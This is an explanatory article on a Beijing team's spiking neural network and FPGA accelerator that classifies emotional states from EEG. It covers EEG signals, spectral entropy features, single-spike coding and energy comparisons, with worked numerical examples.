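# A neuromorphic accelerator that classifies emotions from EEG in 18 microseconds

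## What was reported in November 2026, and what does a reader need to know to follow it?

The Dynamic Adaptive Spiking Neural Network (DA-SNN) is a computer model that classifies a person's emotional state from electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of the brain's electrical activity with electrodes on the scalp. Engineers at the Beijing Institute of Technology built the model and a hardware accelerator, a circuit designed to run it, and reported both in the journal *National Science Review*. Neuroscience News' *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain's Emotion Waves* (2026), a 3 November account that credits the institute and the journal as its source, reports that the system classifies one stretch of recording in 18 microseconds (millionths of a second), using 2.66 microjoules of energy. EEGNet, the standard network the team used for comparison, took milliseconds and about forty times as much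 energy. The system's accuracy reached 96.85% on SEED, a widely used set of EEG recordings.

The team ran the system on an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), an off-the-shelf chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure for a given design. The accuracy figures come from five EEG datasets that other laboratories had recorded (SEED, SEED-IV, SEED-V, DEAP and DREAMER), not from people wearing a new device.

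DA-SNN is a spiking neural network (SNN), a neural network whose units communicate by brief all-or-nothing events in time instead of continuous numbers. An earlier SNN, described in *EEG based emotion classification using spiking neural networks*, scored 96.67% on SEED. The Beijing team's top accuracy is 0.18 percentage points higher, a gap too small to mean much when the two groups may have divided the recordings differently for training and testing. Yuan, Wei and Liu (2025), in *Spiking neural networks for EEG signal analysis using wavelet transform*, and Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ELAI-SGCN*, also proposed spiking networks for EEG emotion recognition. The November report stands out for the time and energy each classification takes, and because the team designed the network and the circuit together. A review by Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026), *Spiking neural networks for EEG signal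 analysis*, describes a gap between theoretical advances in spiking networks and their practical use on EEG, which a working circuit with measured energy partly fills.

### What EEG records

Nerve cells in the outer layer of the brain produce small electric currents. When many thousands of neighbouring cells are active at the same time, their combined currents produce a voltage that spreads through fluid, skull and skin to the scalp. The voltage there is typically between 10 and 100 microvolts (millionths of a volt), tens of thousands of times less than a household battery's. An electrode measures this voltage relative to a reference electrode elsewhere on the head, an amplifier increases it, and a converter turns it into a number at regular intervals.

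The sampling rate is the number of readings taken from each electrode per second. A recording can only represent oscillations up to half its sampling rate. A few hundred readings a second are enough to capture most of what researchers look for in scalp EEG, but some equipment takes more. *仅3克，全球最轻、最小的无创脑机一体化系统发布* (陈, 2026) describes a three-gram wireless device from Tianjin University that takes 1,000 readings a second. At that rate, a cap with 32 electrodes would produce 32,000 numbers every second.

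EEG tracks brain activity from one millisecond to the next and requires no surgery, which is why, according to Liu and colleagues, it is widely used in emotion recognition. In *aBCIs*, a tutorial on affective brain-computer interfaces (systems that respond to a user's emotional state), Wu suggests that brain signals may also be popular because they directly measure the organ where emotions originate. Scalp EEG is less direct than this implies. The skull smears the voltages, so each electrode picks up a mixture from a broad patch of brain, and many different patterns of activity inside the head can produce the same pattern outside it.

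Researchers usually describe an EEG signal by how strongly it oscillates at different frequencies. They divide the range into five bands, whose boundaries vary slightly between laboratories.

| Band | Approximate range (cycles per second, Hz) | A condition in which it is often prominent |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | 0.5 to 4 | Deep sleep |
| Theta | 4 to 8 | Drowsiness, some memory tasks |
| Alpha | 8 to 13 | Relaxed wakefulness with the eyes closed |
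| Beta | 13 to 30 | Alertness, active concentration |
| Gamma | Above 30 | Some perceptual and attention tasks |

No single frequency band corresponds to one emotion, so a classifier has to find combinations of bands and electrode positions that differ, on average, between emotional conditions. *EEG-ERnet* (2025), for instance, applies a convolutional network to the rhythms in these bands. DA-SNN starts from power spectral entropy, a related quantity that measures how evenly a signal's power is spread across frequencies.

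The differences are hard to find because the electrodes also pick up much else. A blink can produce a deflection larger than the brain signal. Tension in the jaw, neck or forehead adds muscle activity whose frequencies overlap with the beta and gamma bands, so a careless analysis can mistake it for brain activity. Mains wiring adds a hum at 50 or 60 Hz, and sweat or a shifting electrode makes the baseline wander. Most brain activity also has nothing to do with the emotion in question. Neuroscience News reports that DA-SNN was notably robust against random (Gaussian) noise, slow drift and muscle artefacts.

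Laboratories and clinics reduce noise through careful preparation. *杭州造出会"读脑术"的脑机，90秒，读懂你的情绪* (杨, 2026) describes the conventional procedure, in which the person washes their hair, technicians apply conductive paste and fit a cap, often with 32 or more channels, and the person then has to wash their hair again. The same newspaper report covers a Hangzhou company that records only from the forehead, using stick-on gel electrodes. Its chairman says forehead signals are enough to reflect the emotional state of the whole brain. That is a manufacturer's claim about its own product, and the forehead is close to the eyes and directly over the muscles used in frowning, both of which can add noise. Like any wearable, the device gains comfort but records fewer and often noisier signals.

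### What an emotion classifier outputs

To decode emotion from EEG, researchers cut a recording into short windows, often a few seconds or less, and a classifier assigns each window to one of a small number of categories chosen in advance. During training, a program adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels on a set of example windows as often as possible. Those numbers usually stay fixed after training. Each run on a new window is called an inference, and the figures of 18 microseconds and 2.66 microjoules are for one inference.

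*The Promise of Spiking Neural Networks for Ubiquitous Computing* (2025), a survey, sorts emotion classifiers by their output. Some choose among discrete labels, and these are usually tested on SEED. According to *Cross-subject generalization for EEG emotion recognition*, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University recorded SEED from 15 people watching Chinese film clips meant to evoke a positive, neutral or negative emotional state. Every window of EEG recorded during a clip gets that clip's label, even if the viewer felt something else at that moment. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

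Other classifiers rate each window of EEG on scales, most commonly valence (from unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (from calm to excited). Fear is low in valence and high in arousal; contentment is the reverse. The DEAP and DREAMER datasets contain ratings of this kind. For DEAP, 32 healthy participants each watched 40 one-minute music videos while a 32-channel system recorded their EEG. After each video, they rated their state on nine-point scales for valence, arousal, dominance (how much in control they felt) and liking. This produced 1,280 rated viewings, a small dataset for machine learning.

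Researchers commonly split the nine-point rating scale near its middle and ask the classifier only for "high" or "low". Valence ratings of 5.5 and 9 then fall in the same category, while ratings of 4.5 and 5.5 fall in opposite ones. If the two categories are equally common, chance accuracy is 50%.

An accuracy figure means little without the name of the dataset. The earlier spiking network that scored 96.67% on SEED scored 74% for arousal, 78% for valence, 80% for dominance and 86.27% for liking on DEAP, even though chance accuracy is higher on DEAP. The Beijing team's 96.85% is also a score on SEED, and it may not hold for a person whose recordings were not used in training, depending on how the team designed its tests.

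### Ordinary neurons and spiking neurons

EEGNet, which *A brain-inspired generative model for EEG-based cognitive state identification* (2025) describes as a compact convolutional network for brain-computer interfaces, consists of ordinary artificial neurons. "Convolutional" means that the network slides small learned filters along the signal and applies the same filter at every position. Each neuron takes a list of input numbers $x_i$, multiplies each by a learned weight $w_i$, adds the results together with a constant $b$, and passes the sum through a simple function $f$:

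$$y = f\left(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\right)$$

A common choice for $f$ replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output $y$ is a continuous number, which goes to the next layer. A plain neuron of this type has no memory, so its output depends only on its current inputs. In a straightforward implementation, the hardware performs every multiplication at every step, even when the input is zero.

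The most common spiking neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Engineers borrowed it from a simplified description of a nerve cell, in which charge builds up across the cell's membrane, leaks away, and triggers a pulse when it reaches a certain level. The neuron has one internal quantity, the membrane potential $V$. In continuous time it obeys

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t)$$

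where $I(t)$ is the incoming current, $R$ sets how strongly that current acts, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the level to which the potential returns when nothing arrives. The time constant $\tau$ sets how slowly it gets there. Digital hardware works in steps, so designers use a stepwise version, here with the resting level at zero:

$$V[t] = \lambda\,V[t-1] + \sum_i w_i\,s_i[t]$$

The input $s_i[t]$ is 1 if neuron $i$ of the previous layer fired at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The leak factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the old potential that remains after one step. If $V[t]$ reaches the threshold $\theta$, the neuron fires a spike and its potential resets to zero.

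Suppose a neuron has a leak factor of 0.9, a threshold of 1 and a single input with weight 0.6. Its potential starts at zero, and the input fires at steps 1 and 3.

| Step | Left from the previous step | Added by the input | Potential | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | No spike |
| 2 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 | No spike |
| 3 | 0.9 × 0.54 = 0.486 | 0.6 | 1.086 | Spike, reset to 0 |

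Neither input spike could have triggered the neuron alone, but together they do because the second arrives while enough of the first remains. If the second spike had come at step 5 instead, the first spike's contribution would have decayed to 0.394, the total would have reached only 0.994, and the neuron would not have fired. An ordinary neuron with the same weight and no constant term would output 0.6, 0 and 0.6 for the sequence 1, 0, 1, and the spacing of the inputs would not affect any of its outputs.

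A spiking network can carry information in how often a neuron fires or in exactly when it fires. Many networks use the firing rate, which takes several spikes to express one number. DA-SNN uses single-spike temporal coding, in which the time of a neuron's spike represents a value, and earlier spikes represent stronger values. Unlike the standard neuron in the example, which could fire again after each reset, a neuron in DA-SNN fires at most once per inference.

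### Why event-driven computing can save energy

Neuromorphic hardware uses event-driven circuits modelled loosely on neurons. *Neuromorphic Devices and Computing for Sensing, Memory, and Control* (Zhu, Schaffer and Yang, 2026) covers devices that imitate structures inside a single cell and others that imitate whole brain networks. The Beijing accelerator is among the more conventional designs because it uses an FPGA, which is made of ordinary digital logic. It is neuromorphic because of the way it schedules its work.

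Part of the saving comes from simpler arithmetic. A spike is either 0 or 1, so multiplying a weight by it means either adding the weight or doing nothing, and adding takes a simpler circuit than multiplying. An ordinary layer of 50 neurons, each connected to the same 100 inputs, performs 100 × 50 = 5,000 multiplications and about as many additions. If 35 of those inputs fire once each and the rest stay silent, a spiking layer of the same size needs 35 × 50 = 1,750 additions, plus the operations for leaks and thresholds.

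The average firing rate in DA-SNN was about 35%. Neuroscience News reports that this halves the theoretical amount of computation compared with a conventional dense network. Most of the fortyfold advantage over EEGNet must therefore have other causes.

Spiking saves computation only if the total number of spikes is low enough. If the same layer used a rate code and 35 inputs fired at each of ten time steps, it would need 17,500 additions, more than three times the number in the ordinary layer. EEG tends to produce many spikes. In *UDC-SNN*, a system that recognises emotion from both brain and heart signals, the heart network had spiking rates of 0.14 to 0.16, while the EEG network's were around 0.47. These rates depend on the encoder as well as the signal, but they suggest that EEG is one of the harder signals to process efficiently with spikes. Limiting each neuron to one spike directly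 caps the total.

Moving data also uses energy. A conventional processor has separate memory and arithmetic units and moves weights and intermediate results between them. Sun, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromorphic Technologies for Neuroengineering*, list this traffic among the main causes of high energy use and delay in devices near the body. An event-driven circuit needs to fetch a weight only when a spike arrives that uses it. Its processing units can also stay idle between spikes, whereas much of a simple clocked circuit switches at every tick even when there is nothing to compute.

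Spiking hardware has also shown gains in speed and energy use on other tasks. In *An FPGA-Based Spiking Neural Network for Spatiotemporal Pattern Learning and Classification*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a spiking network on an FPGA and tested it on handwritten digits and five collections of time series. It processed 2.5 to 6 times as many samples per second as versions on an ordinary processor and a graphics processor, and used about a tenth of the energy per sample. But a dedicated circuit usually beats a general-purpose processor at the job it was built for, whether or not it uses spikes, so a comparison across different machines cannot separate the benefit of spiking from the benefit of specialisation.

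Event-driven hardware, which computes only when something happens, also suits many body signals. Sun and colleagues observe that the useful information in these signals often sits in brief transitions, such as the moment a person intends to move or the start of an abnormal burst of brain activity, separated by long uninformative stretches. The fit is less obvious for emotion, because a mood can last for minutes and appears in EEG mostly as statistical shifts in the strength of rhythms, without a clear beginning. DA-SNN handles this by computing features of each time window, filtering out the less informative ones, and converting the rest into spikes, which serve as events. This conversion can fail, since drift, movement or a displaced sensor can generate false events or suppress real ones, a risk that Sun and colleagues raise for event-driven sensing in general.

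### Why the team wanted it for wearables

The accelerator is meant for a small device that a person could wear throughout the day. According to Neuroscience News, the hoped-for uses include continuous mental health monitoring, psychiatric diagnosis and assistive technology, but power consumption is the obstacle. It says conventional networks drain a portable battery within hours because they do dense, high-precision arithmetic at every sampling point, even when the EEG contains almost no emotional information. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LSNN Model*, similarly argue that detecting depression with wearable EEG sensors requires models light enough for devices with little computing power.

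A wearable could avoid heavy computation by sending its raw recording to a phone or a server, but that ties the wearer to a connection, adds delay, and uses energy on the radio instead. The Tianjin device packs electrodes, circuits, battery and wireless transmitter into two cubic centimetres and, at 1,000 readings a second, runs for 8 to 10 hours on a charge, as 陈 reports. Recording and transmission therefore drain the battery in about a working day, even without an emotion classifier. A device that classified emotions on board could transmit one label every few seconds instead of thousands of raw readings, which would also reduce the radio's energy use.

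How much longer the battery would last depends on what else it powers. The amplifiers and converters must run whenever the device records. Sun and colleagues warn that such peripheral circuits can use a substantial share of a system's power and reduce the gains from an efficient processor.

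## How are brain waves turned into single spikes?

Before its spiking layers run, DA-SNN reduces a stretch of EEG to a modest set of numbers and allows each number at most one spike. According to Neuroscience News, the system cuts the recording into time windows, calculates power spectral entropy in each, arranges the values on a two-dimensional grid by electrode position, weakens some of them with a gate, and then converts the results into spikes. This description omits the window length, grid size and equations, but similar systems show typical choices.

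### From voltages to frequencies

*UDC-SNN*, which reads both brain and heart signals, uses one-second windows of 128 readings per electrode, and each window overlaps the previous one by half. Its data came from 23 people who each watched 18 video clips, and these 414 viewings yielded 170,660 windows. *Local Spike Timing Enables Gradient-based Learning in Neural Microcircuits* (2026), whose input stages are more like the Beijing team's, cuts the SEED and DEAP recordings into three-second segments.

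A longer window can separate frequencies that are closer together. Rhythms that differ by less than about one cycle per window are hard to tell apart, so a half-second window separates frequencies about 2 Hz apart, and a three-second window separates frequencies about a third of a hertz apart. The theta band, from 4 to 8 Hz, gets two or three measurements from the short window and about a dozen from the long one. A longer window also adds delay, because no circuit, however fast, can finish analysing a window before it ends.

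The usual tool for estimating power at each frequency is the Fourier transform:

$$X_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N}, \qquad P_k = |X_k|^2$$

Here $x_n$ are the $N$ readings in the window and $P_k$ is the power at $k$ cycles per window. The exponential is compact notation for a cosine wave and a sine wave. The computer multiplies the EEG by each wave, reading by reading, and adds up the products. If the EEG contains a rhythm at that frequency, the products reinforce one another. Otherwise positive and negative products mostly cancel. Adding the squares of the two sums gives the power, regardless of where the rhythm was in its cycle when the window began. A one-second window of 128 readings gives the power at each whole-number frequency from 1 to 64 Hz.

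### Power spectral entropy

The next step replaces this list of powers with a single number for how evenly the power is spread. The computer divides each power by the total to get its share, $p_k = P_k / \sum_j P_j$, and then calculates

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

With base-2 logarithms the result is in bits. Suppose the spectrum has only four frequency bins.

| Shares of total power | Calculation | Entropy |
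|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | An empty bin adds nothing | 0 bits |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.36 + 3 × 0.33 | About 1.36 bits |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 × 0.5 | 2 bits |

A pure rhythm therefore has low entropy and an irregular mixture has high entropy. The maximum for $n$ bins is $\log_2 n$, and designers often divide by it to get a value between 0 and 1. Here, that would turn 1.36 bits into 0.68. The formula is Shannon's general measure of uncertainty. UDC-SNN, for example, applies it to a classifier's output probabilities, where high entropy means that no class is clearly the most probable.

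Power spectral entropy depends on the shape of the spectrum but not its overall size. Doubling every voltage quadruples the power at every frequency, but each frequency's share of the total stays the same, and so does the entropy. This helps when an electrode makes better contact on one day than on another, or when one person's skull is thicker than another's. But it also hides any real strengthening of all rhythms, which could be useful information.

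The measure also doesn't show which frequency dominates. A spectrum with 70% of its power in the alpha range and one with 70% in the beta range both score 1.36 bits. Designers can recover much of this information by calculating entropy separately within each band. Neuroscience News reports that the Beijing team's features represent shifts across frequency bands as well as brain regions and time, which suggests that the team did this. *Local Spike Timing Enables Gradient-based Learning in Neural Microcircuits* extracts entropy sequences in four bands: theta, alpha, beta and gamma. Even this method loses the exact shape of the wave and the relative timing of waves at different electrodes.

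Differential entropy keeps the signal strength that power spectral entropy removes. If the voltages in an EEG band follow a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$, their differential entropy is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e \sigma^2)$, which is essentially the logarithm of the band's power. Doubling every voltage therefore raises it by one bit. *The Promise of Spiking Neural Networks for Ubiquitous Computing* describes EESCN, a spiking emotion classifier that uses differential entropy across EEG bands.

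Noise can change power spectral entropy even though the measure ignores the signal's overall size. If the powers in the four bins are 7, 1, 1 and 1, broad interference that adds one unit to each gives 8, 2, 2 and 2, and the entropy rises from 1.36 to 1.66 bits. Tense muscles can have this effect because their activity covers a wide range of frequencies. Slow drift has less effect because most of its power lies below the theta band, and a system that analyses only frequencies above that range excludes it. That may partly explain the resistance to drift that the Beijing team reported.

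Spectral entropy has also worked well with much simpler classifiers. UDC-SNN cites a 2022 study by Nalwaya and colleagues that combined spectral entropy features from brain and heart signals with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each new example by the most similar stored ones. They reported about 98% accuracy on DREAMER for valence, arousal and dominance, compared with an average of 90.75% for UDC-SNN. The two groups may have divided the data differently, and a nearest-neighbour method benefits greatly when test windows closely resemble training windows. Still, the result suggests that a good part of DA-SNN's accuracy could come from its features rather than its spikes.

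### Placing the electrodes on a grid

Each electrode now has an entropy value for each band and time window. A plain list of these values would not show which electrodes were neighbours, so the Beijing team maps them onto a two-dimensional grid. A grid for 19 common electrode positions, seen from above with the nose at the top, could look like this:

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Fp1 | – | Fp2 | – |
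| F7 | F3 | Fz | F4 | F8 |
| T7 | C3 | Cz | C4 | T8 |
| P7 | P3 | Pz | P4 | P8 |
| – | O1 | – | O2 | – |

In electrode names, F stands for frontal, C for central, T for temporal, P for parietal and O for occipital, with Fp at the very front of the head. Odd numbers are on the left, even numbers are on the right, and z marks the midline. Designers fill the empty grid cells with zeros or estimates from neighbouring electrodes. Each frequency band gets its own grid, as a colour photograph has separate layers for red, green and blue, and successive time windows add more grids.

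The arrangement suits convolutional filters. *Personalized Spiking Neural Networks with Ferroelectric Synapses for EEG Signal Processing* (2026) uses a design that other researchers had developed for decoding imagined movements, with filters three cells wide and three high. It uses these filters because they capture relationships between neighbouring electrodes with few adjustable numbers, or weights. Each filter has nine weights for each layer it reads, whereas connecting each of DEAP's 32 electrodes to 32 neurons would take 1,024.

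However, a flat grid distorts the layout of electrodes on a round head, and it groups signals by how close their electrodes are on the scalp. Matching areas on the left and right of the brain often work together, but the electrodes over one such pair, F7 and F8, sit at opposite edges of the grid. Headsets also have different numbers of electrodes. DREAMER's has only 14, so a grid large enough for a full laboratory cap would be mostly empty.

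### What the gate removes

A learned gate multiplies each feature by a number between 0 and 1. In a common form,

$$g = \sigma(Wx + b), \qquad y = g \odot x$$

where $x$ is the list of features, $W$ and $b$ are learned numbers, $\sigma$ squeezes any value into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ means multiplying element by element. During training, the program adjusts $W$ and $b$ together with the rest of the network, so the gate comes to favour the features that reduce classification errors.

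Suppose two neighbouring electrodes have values of 0.9 and 0.8 and carry nearly the same information. The gate might multiply the first by 0.95 and the second by 0.1, leaving 0.86 and 0.08. It would suppress the second value because it is redundant, whereas a simple cut-off on size would have kept both.

Neuroscience News reports that the Beijing team's gate filters out background noise and suppresses redundant features before the conversion to spikes. The article also calls the feature selection dynamic, which suggests that the gate's multipliers change with each input. A fixed gate would select the same electrodes and bands every time. Several designs fit this description, including one that scores whole bands or electrodes instead of single cells.

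A different spiking system gives a rough idea of how much a module of this kind can add. *Hardware implementation of FPGA-based spiking attention neural network accelerator* describes a network for handwritten digits with channel attention, which weights whole groups of features by their importance. Adding the attention raised accuracy from 93.73% to 94.28%, removing about one error in eleven. A gate may help more with EEG, because digits on a clean background contain little to filter out. But if a feature was uninformative in the people used for training, the gate will tend to suppress it in a new person for whom it matters.

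### One spike per value

In single-spike temporal coding, the system converts each remaining value into a firing time. One simple rule for values between 0 and 1 is $t = T(1 - x)$, where $T$ is the number of time steps available. With ten steps, and a designer's decision to ignore anything below 0.1, four features would become:

| Feature value | Calculation | Spike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 × 0.1 | Step 1 |
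| 0.6 | 10 × 0.4 | Step 4 |
| 0.2 | 10 × 0.8 | Step 8 |
| 0.08 | Below the cut-off | None |

The 0.08 is the redundant feature from the gating example, which would have been 0.8 and fired at step 2 without the gate. Because the gated value causes no spike and no further work, gating before encoding can save energy as well as reduce noise.

These time steps represent how strong a feature was, not when something happened in the EEG window, so a spike at step 1 means that the feature was strong. By contrast, *Local Spike Timing Enables Gradient-based Learning in Neural Microcircuits* converts each entropy sequence into a train of spikes with a version of Ben's Spiker Algorithm, which places spikes so that smoothing them approximately recreates the original curve. The spike trains therefore show how entropy rises and falls within a clip, but each train needs more than one spike.

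Neuroscience News reports that the Beijing team's encoding avoids floating-point division, which divides numbers with a movable decimal point. Division is slow in hardware because a circuit usually computes the quotient one digit at a time, and each digit depends on the one before. FPGAs commonly contain ready-made multipliers but not dividers, so a designer has to build a divider from general-purpose logic.

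A circuit can produce the right spike order without division. If it stores each feature as a whole number from 0 to 255, it can keep the first four of the eight binary digits and subtract the result from 15 to get the step at which the spike fires. A value of 200 becomes 12 and fires at step 3; a value of 60 becomes 3 and fires at step 12. Dropping digits takes almost no circuitry, and subtraction takes little. Alternatively, the circuit can add the feature to a running total at every step and fire when the total reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 12, a value of 6 fires at step 2 and a value of 3 at step 4, which gives the results of 12 ÷ 6 and 12 ÷ 3 by repeated addition. Either method fits the published description.

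The saving applies to spike encoding and not necessarily to the earlier stages. Calculating entropy from its definition takes one division for every frequency bin. With $S$ as the total power, an equivalent formula needs only one:

$$H = \log_2 S - \frac{1}{S}\sum_k P_k \log_2 P_k$$

Logarithms are still needed, but a circuit can look them up in a stored table. The 18 microseconds include all this work only if the team started its timer before the features were ready.

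### Other ways to write a value in spikes

Most alternatives to single-spike coding use more spikes. A rate code would turn a value of 0.7 into about seven spikes in ten time steps. Delta coding produces a spike only when the signal has changed by a set amount since the last spike.

| Code | Spikes for a value of 0.7 | Delay | Effect of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | About 7 in ten steps | The receiver has to count over many steps | Losing one of the 7 spikes lowers the value to 0.6 |
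| Single-spike | 1, at step 3 | Strong values arrive first | Losing the spike erases the value; a one-step shift changes it by 0.1 |
| Change-based | 2 as the signal rises from zero in steps of 0.3, then none while it holds steady | A spike follows each change almost at once | Fluctuations larger than the set amount cause false spikes |

*Brain-inspired AI for Edge Intelligence* (2026), a review, likewise describes rate codes as robust to noise but slow and wasteful of spikes. They are slowest when the spikes are random. If a neuron fires with probability $p$ at each of $n$ steps, the typical error in the estimated rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For $p = 0.7$, this is about 0.14 after ten steps, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 84 steps and about 59 spikes. A single-spike code avoids this counting error. Such codes are not limited to small sensors. *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per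 Neuron* (2026) uses one in networks that process text.

Some single-spike codes don't use exact spike times. Rank-order coding uses only the order in which spikes arrive. The receiving neuron becomes less sensitive with every spike, so it responds most strongly when its most heavily weighted inputs fire first. *Analyzing time-to-first-spike coding schemes* (Bonilla, Gautrais and colleagues, 2022) includes rank-order coding in a common mathematical framework. Another scheme passes on only the first $N$ spikes from a group of $M$ neurons and ignores their order, which fixes the number of spikes in advance. Both schemes tolerate a disturbance that delays every spike equally.

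The noise resistance that the Beijing team reported probably comes from the earlier stages or from training rather than from the single-spike code, because a lone spike is fragile. Each entropy value summarises all the readings in a window, which averages out much of the random noise from the scalp before the system encodes anything, and the gate can suppress features that remain unreliable. A digital circuit also rarely loses a spike by accident.

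The first layer of UDC-SNN applies learned filters to the EEG and passes the results to leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, so training, rather than a fixed encoding rule, determines which patterns cause spikes. The filters multiply continuous numbers, which loses some of the saving from using spikes. The network runs for four time steps, which gave its highest EEG accuracy, 88% to 89%. Accuracy was lower with three or five steps.

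### A test of spike codes on seizures

A January 2026 benchmark on epileptic seizures shows most clearly how much the choice of code matters. In *Hybrid Spike-Encoded Spiking Neural Networks for Real-Time EEG Seizure Detection*, Mehrabi, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2026) used the CHB–MIT collection of scalp recordings, which has 256 readings a second. They cut the recordings into half-second windows with 50% overlap and labelled a window as a seizure if at least a fifth of it fell within a period that clinicians had marked. They split the data by patient, training on 70% of the patients and validating on the other 30%.

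The team encoded the EEG voltages directly, without first calculating features such as entropy. Its change-based encoder, a form of delta–sigma modulation, produced a spike when the signal rose above a moving reference level. Its rate encoder produced spikes at random, with a higher probability at higher voltages. The team fed each code separately, and then both together, to a small spiking network and to a larger one with convolution and attention, which gives more weight to the more informative moments.

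| Network | Code | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Change-based | 74.8% | 0.671 |
| Small | Rate | 78.0% | 0.694 |
| Small | Both | 91.8% | 0.834 |
| Larger | Change-based | 82.3% | 0.701 |
| Larger | Rate | 86.6% | 0.747 |
| Larger | Both | 94.7% | 0.893 |

The F1 score combines the share of seizure windows that the network detected with the share of its detections that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. It is a better guide than accuracy here because the study's counts imply that only about a quarter of the validation windows contained seizures. A program that always output "no seizure" would have been right about 75% of the time, as often as the small network with change-based coding.

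Combining the codes in the small network improved results more than switching to the larger network did. Mehrabi and colleagues attribute this to seizures having both abrupt discharges, which change-based spikes mark, and sustained rhythms, which rate-coded spikes follow. The size of the gain is less certain than its direction because the team chose its decision thresholds on the same validation windows it used for scoring.

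The reported spike counts also conflict with the formula for the rate code. Mehrabi and colleagues report that each electrode produced spikes in 5.9% of time steps with the change-based code and 5.4% with the rate code. But their rate formula gives an average reading a firing probability of one half, so the rate code should have produced roughly 64 spikes in a window of 128 readings instead of about 7. The study also used no neuromorphic hardware and measured no energy, so it cannot show which code would drain a battery more slowly.

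The benchmark did not include single-spike coding, so its results do not apply directly to DA-SNN. Even at the reported rates, however, the two codes together would send about 14 spikes per electrode every half-second. A single-spike code with one entropy value for each of four bands would send at most four per electrode in a window of any length. It sends so few because it discards the waveform beforehand. That is reasonable for detecting a mood that shifts the balance of rhythms over many seconds, but risky for detecting a seizure that begins with a sharp discharge.

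## How does the spiking network reach a decision?

Like the encoder, DA-SNN's spiking layers limit each value to one spike per inference, so a neuron can pass on only whether it fired and when. Researchers often call this time-to-first-spike coding. *Neural Architecture Search of Time-to-First-Spike-Coded Spiking Neural Networks* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to recognise emotion from people's eyes. By contrast, earlier large spiking networks needed spike trains up to 1,000 long to approach the accuracy of ordinary networks, according to *A Resource-efficient Spiking Neural Network Accelerator Supporting Emerging Neural Encoding* (2022).

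### Two inputs and one neuron

A standard leaky neuron suits this code badly. Its potential leaks away between spikes, so an early spike ends up counting for less than a late one, although early spikes represent the stronger features. Many designs therefore use a neuron in which each input spike switches on a steady current that lasts until the neuron fires or the inference ends. The potential at time $t$ is

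$$V(t) = \sum_{i:\,t_i < t} w_i\,(t - t_i)$$

where $t_i$ is the arrival time of input $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The sum includes only inputs that have already arrived. DA-SNN's neurons may differ in detail, but this version shows how a network can compute with spike times.

Suppose a neuron with a threshold of 1 receives two features from the encoding example. The first has a value of 0.9, a spike that arrives at step 1, and a weight of 0.2. The second has a value of 0.6, a spike that arrives at step 4, and a weight of 0.3.

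| Step | Added since the previous step | Potential | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | First input arrives |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | None |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | None |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Second input arrives |
| 5 | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 | 1.1 | Output spike |

In continuous time, the potential would reach the threshold at 4.8 steps. In a digital circuit that works in whole steps, the neuron fires at step 5 and then stays silent until the next inference.

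If the second feature were 0.2 instead of 0.6, its spike would arrive at step 8. The first input alone would bring the potential to 1 at step 6, so the neuron would fire before the second input could affect it. If the second input arrived at step 4 but had a weight of −0.3, the potential would peak at 0.6 and then fall by 0.1 per step. The neuron would never fire, which is equivalent to an ordinary neuron outputting zero.

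A layer contains many such neurons, which all receive the same spikes but weight them differently. The layer therefore turns one pattern of spike times into another, which the next layer receives.

### From spike times to an emotion label

The last layer usually has one neuron for each category, so a network for SEED would have three. Suppose the "positive" neuron would fire at step 7, the "neutral" neuron at step 9 and the "negative" neuron at step 10. With a first-to-fire rule, the label is "positive", and the circuit can stop at step 7 without calculating the later steps, so clear cases finish sooner than ambiguous ones.

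Designers can instead remove the threshold from the last layer and choose the neuron with the highest potential after the last time step. This takes longer, but it lets weaker, later features influence the result. It also avoids the problems that can arise with first-to-fire when two neurons fire at the same step or none fires.

Networks whose neurons fire repeatedly can use a simpler rule. *NeuroCARE*, a neuromorphic framework for healthcare devices, counts each output neuron's spikes over all time steps and chooses the neuron with the most. Counting would work poorly if each output neuron could fire only once, because every count would be 0 or 1 and ties would be common. Neuroscience News describes DA-SNN's classifier without specifying a rule, but choosing either the first neuron to fire or the one with the highest potential would suit its single spikes.

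### Integration windows that move

A neuron adds up its inputs over a limited number of steps, called its integration window. In a simple schedule, every layer has a window of fixed length, and each layer starts when the one before it finishes. Three layers with ten steps each then take 30 steps for every input, however strong or weak its features are.

Suppose the second layer's window runs from step 11 to step 20, but all its input spikes arrive between steps 13 and 16. The circuit has no input to add at steps 11 and 12. It cannot stop at step 16, because the currents are still flowing and some neurons may still reach their thresholds. But if every neuron that is going to fire has done so by step 18, the last two steps are also unnecessary.

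Shortening the fixed window risks losing information. In the two-input example, a window ending at step 3 would miss the second spike. A window ending at step 4 would include both spikes, but the potential would be only 0.6 at that point, so the neuron would not fire.

Neuroscience News reports that DA-SNN adjusts its integration windows to match the incoming spikes and concentrates its computation where they carry the most information, but it gives no formula for moving the windows. One simple method would be to open a layer's window when the first spike arrives and close it a few steps after the previous layer finishes. In the example above, the window could run from step 13 to step 18, taking six steps instead of ten.

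The saving depends on how much work the hardware does at each step. *Efficient spiking convolutional neural networks accelerator with multi-structure compatibility* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a clock-driven circuit that updates its neurons at every time step. In such a circuit, a layer of 50 neurons would make 500 updates in ten steps and 300 in six.

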